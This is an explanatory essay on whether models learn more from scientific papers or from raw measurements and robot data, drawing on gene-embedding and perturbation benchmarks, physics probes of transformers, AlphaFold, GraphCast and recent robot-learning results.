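A computer can check a mathematical proof on its own, but someone has to run an experiment to learn what a gene does. The experiment produces instrument readings and a paper about them, and a model can train on either. The model should learn more from the paper if people have done most of the thinking by the time they write something down (the digestion view), and more from the readings if writing leaves out too much (the grounding view).

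### Gene descriptions and gene readings

Biology offers the most direct comparison. When a gene is active, the cell copies it into RNA. Single-cell sequencing counts those copies, producing a list of numbers for each cell, one per gene, called its gene expression. Models such as scGPT and Geneformer each train on lists from about 30 million cells by predicting hidden parts of them, much as a language model predicts missing words. This training also produces a vector for every gene.

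*Simple and effective embedding model for single-cell biology built from ChatGPT* (Chen and Zou, 2024) describes a much simpler model, GenePT, first released in 2023. Instead of training on cells, Chen and Zou used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to turn a short written description of each gene into a vector. The description of the gene CD24, for example, mentions the diseases and chains of reactions it is involved in. To represent a cell, they averaged the vectors of its genes, giving more weight to the more active ones. GenePT classified genes and cells about as well as models trained on millions of cells, and sometimes better.

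*Language-guided biology* (Zou, 2025) reports one of the widest gaps, on a test of identifying pairs of genes known to share functions. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random true pair above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. GenePT scored 0.82, Geneformer 0.66 and the best earlier method 0.77. GenePT's text descriptions did not state which genes made a pair, but biologists' knowledge of shared functions comes largely from the same literature as the descriptions, which gives text an advantage on this test.

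*Does your model understand genes?* (Kan-Tor, Danziger and colleagues at IBM, 2024) compared text models with models of gene expression, DNA and proteins on 312 properties of genes. For many tasks, counting the words in a gene's description worked about as well as using a large language model. On those tasks, the useful knowledge must have come from the biologists who wrote the descriptions, not from what the language model had learned from the rest of the internet.

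The result of such a comparison also depends on how the test genes were selected. In *Evaluation of input data modality choices on functional gene embeddings*, Brechtmann, Bechtler and colleagues (2023) compared gene vectors based partly on published papers with vectors based only on large-scale measurements. The literature-based vectors were better at predicting lists of disease genes compiled by experts. They lost that advantage on genome-wide association studies, which search the DNA of large numbers of people for variants linked to a trait, whether or not anyone has written about the genes involved. About 95% of life-science publications deal with some 5,000 human proteins, although humans have more than 19,000 protein-coding genes. For genes named in fewer than 50 publications, the measurement-based vectors did better.

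Training data taken from the literature can also contain the answers a model is supposed to predict. Brechtmann and colleagues were using literature-based vectors to predict the results of a newer study of blood fats, and found that the evidence behind those vectors included a 2008 study of the same trait.

### What happens when a gene changes

In a perturbation experiment, biologists switch a gene off or turn it up and measure how the activity of the other genes changes. Predicting the outcome is harder than classifying genes, and more useful for finding drugs. Developers of several cell models said their models could predict these outcomes.

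Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five models pretrained on cells and two other neural networks. One dataset covered 100 genes that biologists had turned up singly and 124 pairs that they had turned up together. The models trained on all the single changes and half the pairs, then predicted the other half. Their rival was a formula that adds the two separate effects:

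predicted (A and B) = measured (A) + measured (B) − measured (unchanged cell)

Suppose the activity of a third gene is normally 5 on a logarithmic scale, 6 after a change to A, and 5.5 after a change to B. The formula predicts 6.5 after both changes. Every model's error was much larger than the formula's.

Biologists are most interested in the cases where two genes interact, so that adding their separate effects gives the wrong answer. These cases made up about 4% of the measurements, and no model was better at finding them than a rule that always predicts no change. For genes whose perturbations were not in the training data, none of the models consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average of the training results.

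A linear model pretrained on perturbations in a different type of cell did best. Pretraining on ordinary cells did little better than starting from random vectors. This fits Sutton's argument that a learner needs to see the consequences of actions. Data from millions of undisturbed cells show which genes tend to be active together, but not which of them affects the others.

Written descriptions of genes help more than measurements of ordinary cells in predicting the effects of perturbations. GenePT uses the descriptions, while scGPT is trained on the cell measurements. Zou reports that GenePT's predictions correlated better with the measured results on all six datasets tested. The lead was only 0.01 to 0.07 on five of them, but on the sixth GenePT scored 0.79 and scGPT 0.29.

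Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison, of more than 600 models, in *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*. On the main dataset, with about 2,000 perturbations in each of four cell lines, the ten best sets of gene vectors all came from existing biological knowledge, and five of them were versions of GenePT. The best set came from a network of known relationships between proteins. In one cell line, its vectors closed 77% of the gap between the accuracy of predicting the average result and the highest accuracy that experimental error allows. The researchers work at GenBio AI, which makes some of the cell models that performed worse, so they had no obvious reason to favour the knowledge-based vectors.

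To predict the effect of switching off an unfamiliar gene, the program finds genes whose text descriptions have similar vectors, then averages the experimental results of switching those genes off. None of these predictors learned from text alone.

Later results don't all favour text. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) found that GenePT did well on two small datasets, but CellPLM, a model pretrained on cells, was more robust on a genome-wide screen. One possible reason is that such a screen includes many genes that few people have written about. Developers have also begun to pretrain on perturbations. *PerturBERT* was pretrained on about a million records of how cells responded to them, and *CytoWave* (2026) also builds its pretraining around them. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that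 "the jury is still out" and notes that newer scoring methods rate cell models more favourably.

### A cell written out as a sentence

A third approach is to turn the measurements into text. *Cell2Sentence* lists the names of a cell's genes from most to least active and trains a language model on these lists. Models first trained on ordinary language did better than models trained on the lists alone, so something they learned from people's writing helped them model cells.

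Google and Yale scaled this up in 2025. According to Google Research's *Teaching machines the language of biology*, they trained versions of Google's open Gemma models on more than a billion tokens of cell data, labels and scientific text. They used the largest, with 27 billion parameters, to look for a drug that would make tumours more visible to the immune system, but only where a little interferon, an immune signal, was already present. The drug would do this by increasing antigen presentation, in which cells display fragments of their proteins on their surface.

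The model picked silmitasertib. Google's *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* reports that in the laboratory, silmitasertib had no effect alone, a low dose of interferon had a modest effect, and the two together raised antigen presentation by roughly 50%. *Scaling Large Language Models For Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis* adds that the model had not been trained on the type of cell used in the test.

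An experiment confirmed this prediction, though in cells in a dish and not in patients. The result doesn't show how much the language training contributed. To find out, researchers could repeat the search with a model of the same size trained only on cell data.

### A planet's path without gravity

Physics provides a cleaner test of what a model learns from measurements alone, because the right answer is known. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them with a single law, in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them:

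F = G m₁m₂ / r²

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a transformer would make the same step. They trained one on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems, a total of 20 billion tokens. It predicted planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

To find out whether it had learned Newton's mechanics, they developed what they call an inductive bias probe. It tests how a model generalises from a few examples. The researchers invent a quantity that depends only on the true state of a solar system, meaning its masses, relative positions and velocities. They train the model further on a small sample of that quantity and record its guesses for other cases, then repeat this with many invented quantities. In the simplest version, with yes-or-no answers, the probe gives two scores:

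R = P(same guess | same state)

D = 1 − P(same guess | different states)

A model that always answered "yes" would score 1 on R but 0 on D, so showing that a model relies on the state requires both scores. For orbits, the team used a graded version with 100 invented quantities. The transformer often made similar guesses for very different states and different guesses for similar ones.

The researchers then trained the model to predict the force itself, and had a program search for the formula that best matched the model's predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which is nonsense. The program found Newton's law every time when it used predictions from a comparison model that received the true state.

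The test was harsh in one respect. Newton's formula includes the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier sun, so a record of positions contains very little information about it. However, three of the five formulas also left out the distance, which the positions do contain.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) raise the main objection in *From Kepler to Newton*, where they blame the way Vafa and colleagues set up the training. Vafa and colleagues sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and gave the transformer a separate token for each bin instead of a number. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring bins were no more related than any other two tokens. Even after training, the transformer's map of space was too distorted to give reliable distances.

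Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, the network in effect learned Kepler's description: the researchers could read the shape of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² of 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, it in effect learned Newton's description, and they could read the force almost perfectly (0.999) but the ellipse less well.

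A standard approximation shows why a short memory helps. If a is the acceleration due to gravity and Δt the time between observations, then

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. A network given only two positions can't predict the next one by extending a long curve, so it has to compute a, the force divided by the planet's mass. But the network with the longer memory predicted more accurately, so someone selecting models by accuracy would not have chosen the Newtonian one.

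This experiment weakens the claim that transformers can't learn physics from observations, but it doesn't show a transformer discovering physics unaided. Liu and colleagues limited the network's memory to two positions because they already knew that Newtonian mechanics requires no more. Their simulated sun always had the same mass, so the network never had to learn how mass affects the force. They also found the force inside the network by looking for it, but a network can represent a quantity without using it on new tasks, and the original probe tested whether it was used that way. A language model, by contrast, can learn the law from one line of a textbook.

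### Solved structures and reconstructed weather

The best case for training on measurements comes from two Google DeepMind systems that used no prose. AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. GraphCast forecasts the weather up to ten days ahead, and in 2023 it beat the leading physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 test targets. Nobody could have trained either system on written descriptions, because no one describes in prose the position of every atom in a protein or the wind at every height around the globe.

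Neither system learned from raw readings, though.

| Model | What instruments recorded | What the model trained on |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Mostly patterns of scattered X-rays | Positions of named atoms |
| GraphCast | Readings from satellites, balloons, ships and ground stations | A complete grid of temperature, wind, pressure and humidity |
| scGPT | Short fragments of RNA sequence | Counts for each named gene |

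A protein crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of spots, which lacks some of the information needed to locate the atoms. Scientists recover the missing information, calculate a map of the electrons, fit a chain of atoms into it, and check that the bonds have plausible lengths and angles. AlphaFold was trained on about 170,000 of these solved structures, which took decades of work to produce.

GraphCast trained on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Weather stations and satellites leave gaps, so the centre runs a physics-based model and repeatedly corrects it to match the observations. The training data therefore depends on the laws of physics as well as on observations.

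People had already done some of what the witness to the falling cup did, by turning scattered readings into named atoms or a regular map of the air and removing much of the noise. But a list of atoms doesn't explain why a protein has its shape, and AlphaFold had to learn how a sequence determines a shape. These successes are evidence against the idea that a model needs written explanations. They are still consistent with a weaker digestion view, that it helps if someone has cleaned up and organised the data first.

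In 2024 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts introduced GraphDOP, a model that trains on observations themselves, without any reanalysis (a reconstruction of past weather). It makes useful forecasts up to five days ahead, so weather models can learn a lot without the reconstruction. However, the observations still come from instruments that people designed, placed and calibrated to measure quantities such as temperature.

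### What journals leave out

Scientists process measurements by fairly consistent rules, whereas papers also reflect what authors and editors thought worth publishing. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues checked 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration against what had appeared in journals. The agency judged 51% of the trials positive, but going by the journals, 94% were positive. Many of the trials that the agency did not judge positive had gone unpublished, and some had been published in a form that made them look successful. A model trained only on the journals would learn that antidepressant trials almost always succeed, and a better training method would not correct this.

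More papers on a subject don't necessarily make the published record more reliable. Brechtmann and colleagues cite evidence that published protein interactions are less reliable for proteins that more people have studied. Papers also leave out techniques that scientists don't think to mention, as physicists discovered when they tried to build a laser from journal articles.

Measurements have selection effects too. Many proteins don't form crystals, so crystallographers solved fewer of their structures, and the cell lines in the perturbation tests were mostly cancer lines because those are easy to grow. But instruments usually record failed experiments as accurately as successful ones. If laboratories shared all their readings, models could learn from the failures as well.

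### Predicting results that nobody has published

Despite these faults, a model trained on papers can be good at guessing how an experiment came out. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) introduced BrainBench, a test that pairs the real abstract of a new study with a version that has the same background and method but a different result. Language models chose the real one about 81% of the time and neuroscientists about 63%. BrainGPT, a model with extra training on neuroscience papers, did better still.

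Choosing between two written outcomes is much easier than predicting one from scratch, and a model may partly be picking the version that sounds more like a published paper. The result also reveals little about how the models succeed. In a follow-up, Xiaoliang Luo, Michael Ramscar and Bradley Love trained models on neuroscience papers with the text reversed, and these models also beat the experts. Because a reversed paper gives its conclusions before its reasons, the models seem to use patterns across many findings rather than follow each paper's argument. This supports the claim that text is dense in information more than the claim that it exposes thinking.

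Researchers have since tested other fields. Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that were unpublished at its training cut-off, whose results it can't simply have remembered. Text is unusually useful training data for this field, because the experiments measured how people respond to words.

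Results in AI research were harder to predict. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025) gave models two ideas for improving an AI system and asked which had worked better. On a set of questions about language processing, a language model with extra training on past comparisons and access to papers was right 64% of the time, compared with 49% for human experts. Without that training, even strong models of the time did no better than chance across the full test. Training on many papers evidently wasn't enough, and the models also needed training on outcomes.

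### Text from before a discovery

Another way to rule out memory is to train a model only on text from before a certain date. In 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues did this with materials science abstracts. Their program learned a vector for each word from the words around it, then ranked materials by how close their vectors were to the vector for "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. A material could rank highly even if no abstract mentioned it alongside that word. The researchers tested a series of cut-off years and found that, on average, a material in the top 50 was eight times as likely to be studied as a thermoelectric within the next five years as a randomly chosen unstudied one.

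The literature of the time evidently contained clues that its readers had not yet used. But the test counted materials that scientists later studied, and scientists choose what to study partly by reading the same papers. A program could score well by predicting what scientists would study, even if the materials turned out to be poor.

Brechtmann and colleagues ran a similar test on measurements. They trained a program to recognise epilepsy genes from a 2017 list, using gene vectors that contained no literature. Later publications linked four of its five top-ranked genes outside the list to epilepsy. The fifth had already been linked to it in a 2008 paper that the list had missed. The sample is small, and the program needed an expert's list to start from, but the measurements clearly held information that people had not yet written up.

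Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a far more demanding test: train a model only on what physicists knew before Einstein's general theory of relativity and see whether it can derive the theory. Researchers at the University of Zurich and elsewhere have built historical models for other purposes. They trained their Ranke-4B models on about 80 billion tokens of text from before dates such as 1913. That is about half a percent of the text used for Llama 3, so if such a model failed to derive general relativity, the reason might only be too little training text. A success would be much more informative, provided the training text contained no later footnotes or misdated books.

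### Matching the source to the question

Papers are better training data for questions whose answers combine many different experiments. In tests by Kan-Tor and colleagues, text models were better than expression models at predicting how genes help regulate other genes, which biologists work out from many kinds of evidence. Expression models tended to be better at predicting where a gene is active, which is close to what their data record. Papers also help identify which experiments are worth doing, as BrainBench and the work on thermoelectrics indicate.

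Measurements are better than papers when the answer is a shape or a precise quantity, and when laboratories have collected a large amount of data in a consistent form. They are also better for genes and materials that few people have studied. For the effects of an intervention, neither papers nor passive measurements are a good substitute for records of earlier interventions.

Researchers can usually use both papers and raw measurements. Cole and colleagues got their best predictions of genetic changes by combining gene vectors from several sources. They trained the combination on the results of real perturbations.

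## What each view predicts for robots, and what robots have shown

Engineers who train robots have less to work with than biologists, who can combine papers with measurements because they have plenty of both. Hardly anyone has written down how firmly to grip a wet plate, for example, although people have published countless recipes.

If text is valuable because of the human thought in it, robots should improve slowly until people supply that thought some other way, such as through instructions, demonstrations or labels. If text is just one kind of data among several, robots should improve as language models did, once engineers have comparable amounts of robot data and computing power. If text leaves out too much about the world, a robot that sees and acts should learn things it could not learn from any amount of text. The same reasoning leads to predictions about driving and scientific instruments.

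| | Digestion view | Parity view | Grounding view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | Slow progress unless people add knowledge through language, demonstrations or labels | Gains like those of text models once data and computing power match | Seeing and acting produce skills that text can't |
| Driving | Knowledge from text helps most in rare situations, such as an unfamiliar warning sign | Steady gains from more recorded driving, whatever the starting model | Practice on the road matters more than any description |
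| Instrument data | Models do best on readings that scientists have already cleaned and named | Raw readings work as well as papers at equal scale and in a suitable format | Records of interventions are worth more than papers |

Most robot data come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot while a computer records its camera images and joint movements. These recordings contain human decisions as well as perception and action, so a robot's success in learning from them is consistent with both the digestion forecast and the grounding forecast. To test the forecasts separately, researchers need to keep the robot data fixed and vary what the model learned beforehand.

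The parity forecast is still hard to test because robot datasets are small. Levine told Patel in 2025 that his company's robot data were 10 to 100 times smaller than the datasets used to train models on text and images together. One of the larger experiments below used 500 hours of robot recordings. At the rate Google uses to convert recordings into tokens for Gemini, that is about 470 million tokens, roughly 1/3,000 of the number in Chinchilla's training text.

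### Starting from language or from video

A vision-language-action model starts from a network already trained on web text and captioned pictures. Physical Intelligence, Levine's company, starts with an open language model from Google and adds a network that processes camera images and an "action expert" that produces motor commands. If someone tells the robot to clean the kitchen, the model may write out a step, such as picking up the sponge, which the action expert then turns into movement. Earlier models output movements as text tokens, but Levine says dexterous tasks need smoother and more precise control.

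*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what such a robot can and can't do. It can follow an instruction to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, because it learned who she is from the web and how to move a can from robot data. But it fails to untie a shoelace if nobody has demonstrated that.

A world-action model starts from a video generator and, as the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains, learns to predict both what the cameras will see and what the robot will do. Ye and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, built one called DreamZero. They split its task into two parts:

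P(V, A | O, q, c) = P(V | O, q, c) × P(A | O, V, q)

V is the future video, A the robot's actions, O what its cameras have seen so far, q the position of its joints, and c the written instruction. The first factor predicts a video of the task being done, which the model can largely do from its training on web video. The second predicts which motor commands would produce the movements in that video. The model learns this link between video and motor commands from robot data, which is one answer to Byrnes's point that a video of someone folding a shirt doesn't contain the signals that moved the hands.

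Vincent Sitzmann, a computer scientist at MIT, is among those who prefer video. He told Woods (2026), in *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, that "language is the wrong language for embodied intelligence", because the physical world is continuous and text comes in discrete pieces. Chen (2025), in *Video as the Language of Embodied Intelligence*, a thesis that Sitzmann co-supervised, adds that language models with vision often can't estimate distances. Sitzmann concedes that video models have a weakness, which he calls the "goldfish problem". In a version of Minecraft generated by a video model, a player who looks away from a mountain and back may find it gone.

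### Which start works better?

Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of teleoperation, recorded in 22 places such as homes, shops and offices. They compared it with two vision-language-action models, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's own GR00T N1.6. They used two versions of each, one with no earlier robot training and one already trained on thousands of hours of data from other robots. All four then trained on the same 500 hours. The researchers tested the models in unfamiliar rooms with unfamiliar objects and scored them by the average share of a task that the robot completed.

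| Tasks | DreamZero | Language start, same robot data | Language start, thousands of extra hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 62.2% | Near zero | 27.4% |
| Absent from the training data | 39.5% | Under 1% | 16.3% |

The new tasks included ironing, painting and untying shoelaces. The language-based models often reached for an object and tried to grasp it, whatever the instruction was. Larger language-based models did no better. In a smaller follow-up experiment with easy tasks, they scored zero, while DreamZero scored 21% with 5 billion parameters and 50% with 14 billion.

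Scores that count partial progress make these robots look more capable than they are. On new tasks with a different robot, DreamZero made 49% progress on average but finished only 9 of its 40 attempts (22.5%), compared with 5 of 40 (12.5%) for GR00T and 3 of 40 (7.5%) for π0.5.

Most of DreamZero's failures began with a bad video prediction, which the robot then followed accurately. *mimic-video* (2025) supports this diagnosis. Its action network could produce the right movements after very little robot training when it was given information from the real future frames. In *TAPESTRY* (2026), a model that learned to predict video and actions together scored 78%, a version that started from random parameters scored 13%, and one that stopped predicting video during robot training scored 0%.

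These results are a problem for a digestion view that gives words a special role, because a model that had learned from more language did worse with the same robot data. But DreamZero still depended on people's help. It takes written instructions through a text encoder, and its robot data record what human operators chose to do. V-JEPA 2 learned from video without captions, but it also needed someone to supply its intermediate goals.

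Other comparisons favour language. *OpenWAM* (2026) describes a video-based model pretrained on 6,369 hours of robot recordings, simulations and human video, and compares it with rivals on eight simulated benchmarks. The model came first on one of them, by about four points. On LIBERO-Plus, which varies conditions such as the lighting, the camera angle and the wording of instructions, the best language-based model scored 89.0% and the best video-based one 83.4%. Language-based models also led when robots trained in tidy scenes were tested in cluttered ones. The models had trained on different data, so the scores don't isolate the effect of starting from language or video, but they show that starting from video isn't always better in unfamiliar conditions.

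The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a better-controlled experiment, GroundingPI, which changed only the pretrained model and kept the action expert, robot data and training budget fixed. In every unfamiliar setting, the best starting point was a model trained for visual grounding, which usually means finding the part of a picture that a phrase refers to. A phrase like "the blue cup on the left" labels a place in the picture, and such labels are the kind of human help that robots need according to the digestion view.

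Success rates may also hide differences in how models behave. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) found that video-based models often moved the right object further towards its goal and disturbed other objects less. The researchers caution that this is an association, and that they did not show that predicting the future caused the better behaviour.

### Language models at the controls

Since 2025, a third approach has become competitive, in which a general-purpose language model operates the robot by writing and running code. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test from November with a simulated humanoid that has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model got five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and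 details.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43, and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, and Astra succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But across all the models, only five dishes were in the dishwasher rack at the end of 90 episodes, and no episode ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

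Knowledge learned from text explains some of these successes well. A model can work out a sum, a melody or a checkmate from what people have written, and pressing the right key is then a fairly simple movement. Text also covers dishwashers thoroughly, so a lack of general knowledge probably doesn't explain the dropped plate. In the ICLWorld trials, agents did far worse with robots than with computers. Liu and colleagues gave them the same kind of interface for both, so the interface can't explain the gap. On the hardest robot tasks, neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor GPT-6 Astra scored above 8.3%.

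*全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a 华尔街见闻 article about another set of simulated tests, reports a similar division. Four general-purpose models beat dedicated robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a dedicated model called Paimon at tasks such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. In one trial, a model recognised a cooking pot but took hold of it awkwardly. After a written hint to grip the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. The model could already make the movement but lacked advice that people seldom need to write down.

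Models can also get human help through the tools they use. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* reports that none of twelve leading models could match the reliability of human-written robot programs in a single attempt. Even the best models failed without ready-made functions designed by people. In July 2026, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4.7 was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at a series of tasks with a robot dog, though it struggled to move a beach ball precisely.

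Progress since then has been fast. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, ranks two language models at the top, ahead of every dedicated robot model. Among 21 language models, coding skill had a rank correlation of 0.81 with robot-control skill, which is what we'd expect if most of the ability came from general training. But Astra was rated 382 points higher than its coding scores predicted. On Playground's scale, that multiplies the odds of outscoring a rival by 10^(382/400), or about nine. Playground suspects that companies have begun training their models specifically on robots, though its public results can't confirm this. If they have, Astra's 61 successes are weaker evidence of what a model can learn from text.

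Even the best language model is slow and expensive. In one test with real robots, it fully finished one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each one it completed took about 30 minutes and cost about $115.

### Video of people using their hands

Footage of people doing chores falls between text and raw recordings. A person loading a dishwasher chooses which plate to pick up first and where to hold it, and the video shows those choices but not the reasons for them. Such footage should help a robot only a little if text is valuable because it contains explanations, but much more if a record of skilled choices is enough.

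Ye and colleagues added just 12 minutes of first-person video to DreamZero's training. It showed people doing nine tasks that were new to the robot, with no record of forces or joint movements. DreamZero's average progress on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. Using 20 minutes of video from a different robot instead raised it to 55.4%. The gain from the human video would be remarkable for so little footage, but the standard errors are large (7.6 points before and 10.4 after). The gain is only about 1.2 times its own uncertainty, so it could be partly luck.

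*OpenWAM* used human video on a larger scale, with 1,442 hours of first-person recordings in its final training mixture. In its earlier experiments, adding human video to robot recordings improved results in unfamiliar scenes, while the robot recordings did more to connect visual input to movements the robot could carry out. The team discarded stretches where the hands left the picture and recordings without a valid description in words. The video was therefore not fully raw, since people had selected and labelled it.

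Researchers can also extract the hand movements from such video and treat them as if they were a robot's. *IronMind* (2026) describes human and robot movements by their position relative to the camera, so that one model can learn from both. It also cites growing evidence that the quality and variety of the data matter as well as the amount.

The few scaling results for robot models don't yet form the smooth curves that engineers use to plan the training of language models. Ye and colleagues tested only one amount of human video, and they say that evidence for scaling laws in robot models is lacking. They found that 500 hours of varied robot data produced 50% progress on easy tasks, compared with 33% for 500 hours of repetitive demonstrations. The effect of model size is less consistent. DreamZero's score more than doubled between 5 and 14 billion parameters, but in *OpenWAM*'s simulations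 a 14-billion-parameter video generator beat a 5-billion-parameter one by only 1.4 points.

### What a camera can't feel

Rodney Brooks, who has built robots for decades, including humanoids at MIT, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that more video won't make humanoids dexterous. He was responding to plans by Figure and Tesla to train humanoids on video of people at work. Figure argued that its robots see and move much as people do, so they can learn directly from everyday human video. Tesla had workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded T-shirts and picked things up.

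Brooks starts from three successes of machine learning: speech recognition, image labelling and language models. In each, he says, engineers fed the computer signals that people had already learned to record and send to one another. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Cameras and screens preserve what a viewer needs, and writing does the same for a reader. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record touch and play it back to someone else.

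This is close to the digestion view, although Brooks applies it to sound and pictures as well as text. On his view, a recording can be useful even if nobody in it explains anything, because generations of engineers have already decided what to keep.

He also gives evidence that touch matters. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, roughly 1,000 of them at each fingertip. In a laboratory video, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles and drops matches and takes about four times as long. She does succeed, though, and she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and her muscles. The video shows that touch makes the task much easier, but not that a robot without touch could never do it.

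The best reply to Brooks comes from his colleague Benjie Holson, who had proposed a set of challenges for humanoid robots that any eight-year-old could do. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson describes visiting Physical Intelligence, whose robots had learned to insert a key and spread peanut butter. He had assumed that both tasks required a sense of force, but the robots used only cameras, and the company had simply collected more demonstrations.

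Holson's visit disproves the strongest reading of Brooks, that vision alone can't produce dexterous skills. But it doesn't support Figure and Tesla's plan to have robots learn by watching strangers do chores, because the robots Holson saw learned from people who had steered them through each task hundreds of times. Brooks's larger claim was about general dexterity, and a robot that needs hundreds of demonstrations for each skill doesn't have that. A fair test would train two robots on the same demonstrations, one with touch sensors and one without, and then give both new tasks.

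### Learning on the job

Levine accepts that predicting video has been a disappointing way to build intelligence. A learner watching the view from a window could spend decades studying the physics of the clouds without learning about the pedestrians. In text, writers have already picked out what people care about.

But he thinks a robot can get some of the same benefit from having a job to do. He asked Patel to imagine watching recordings of sport for a year before finding out that he would have to play tennis. Someone who knew about the tennis from the start would learn far more from the same recordings. Similarly, a robot trying to load a dishwasher has a reason to attend to the plate and ignore the wallpaper.

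Robots can also learn from their own mistakes, and Levine expects this to be easier in a kitchen than on a road. A badly folded T-shirt is easy to notice and fold again. A driver often can't undo a mistake, which is one reason parents let a child wash dishes alone but don't let a teenager learn to drive alone. Once robots are useful enough that people want them around, they could collect experience as they work. In 2025, Levine's median estimate was that a robot able to run a household by itself was five years away.

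Levine has some evidence that robots can go beyond their demonstrations. One of his company's laundry robots accidentally picked up two T-shirts and, when the extra one got in the way, threw it back into the bin. The company hadn't asked anyone to collect data for that. Levine thinks the model combined behaviours it had seen separately. The robot also learned to set a shopping bag upright, though he admits that an operator may have done something similar at some point.

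If Levine is right, a goal can help a robot separate what matters from what doesn't, as human writers do for a language model. Levine is one of the main supporters of the digestion view, so this is a concession to the grounding view. It is only partial because he still wants robots to start with knowledge from the web, and people would usually set their goals.

### Which forecast is ahead

The digestion forecast fits the evidence best so far, provided that demonstrations and chosen footage count as human knowledge as well as words. Every successful system described here depended on at least one of these. Language has helped robots most with deciding what to do and least with controlling contact between a hand and an object, where the grounding view predicted that text would fail. The grounding view also predicted that perception and action can produce broad ability without inherited knowledge,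 but no robot has shown this yet. DreamZero's lead with only 500 hours of robot data gives the parity view some support, but its video generator had also learned to follow written descriptions.

This ranking would be wrong if a robot learned ordinary housework from uncaptioned video and its own trial and error, with no demonstrations and no language model. It could also change if researchers compared robots whose models were pretrained on language, captioned video or uncaptioned video, then trained each on 500, 5,000 and 50,000 hours of the same robot data. If the differences disappeared as the hours increased, the results would favor the parity view. If the robots pretrained on language kept their advantage on new tasks even at 50,000 hours, that would be much stronger evidence for the digestion view than any so far.
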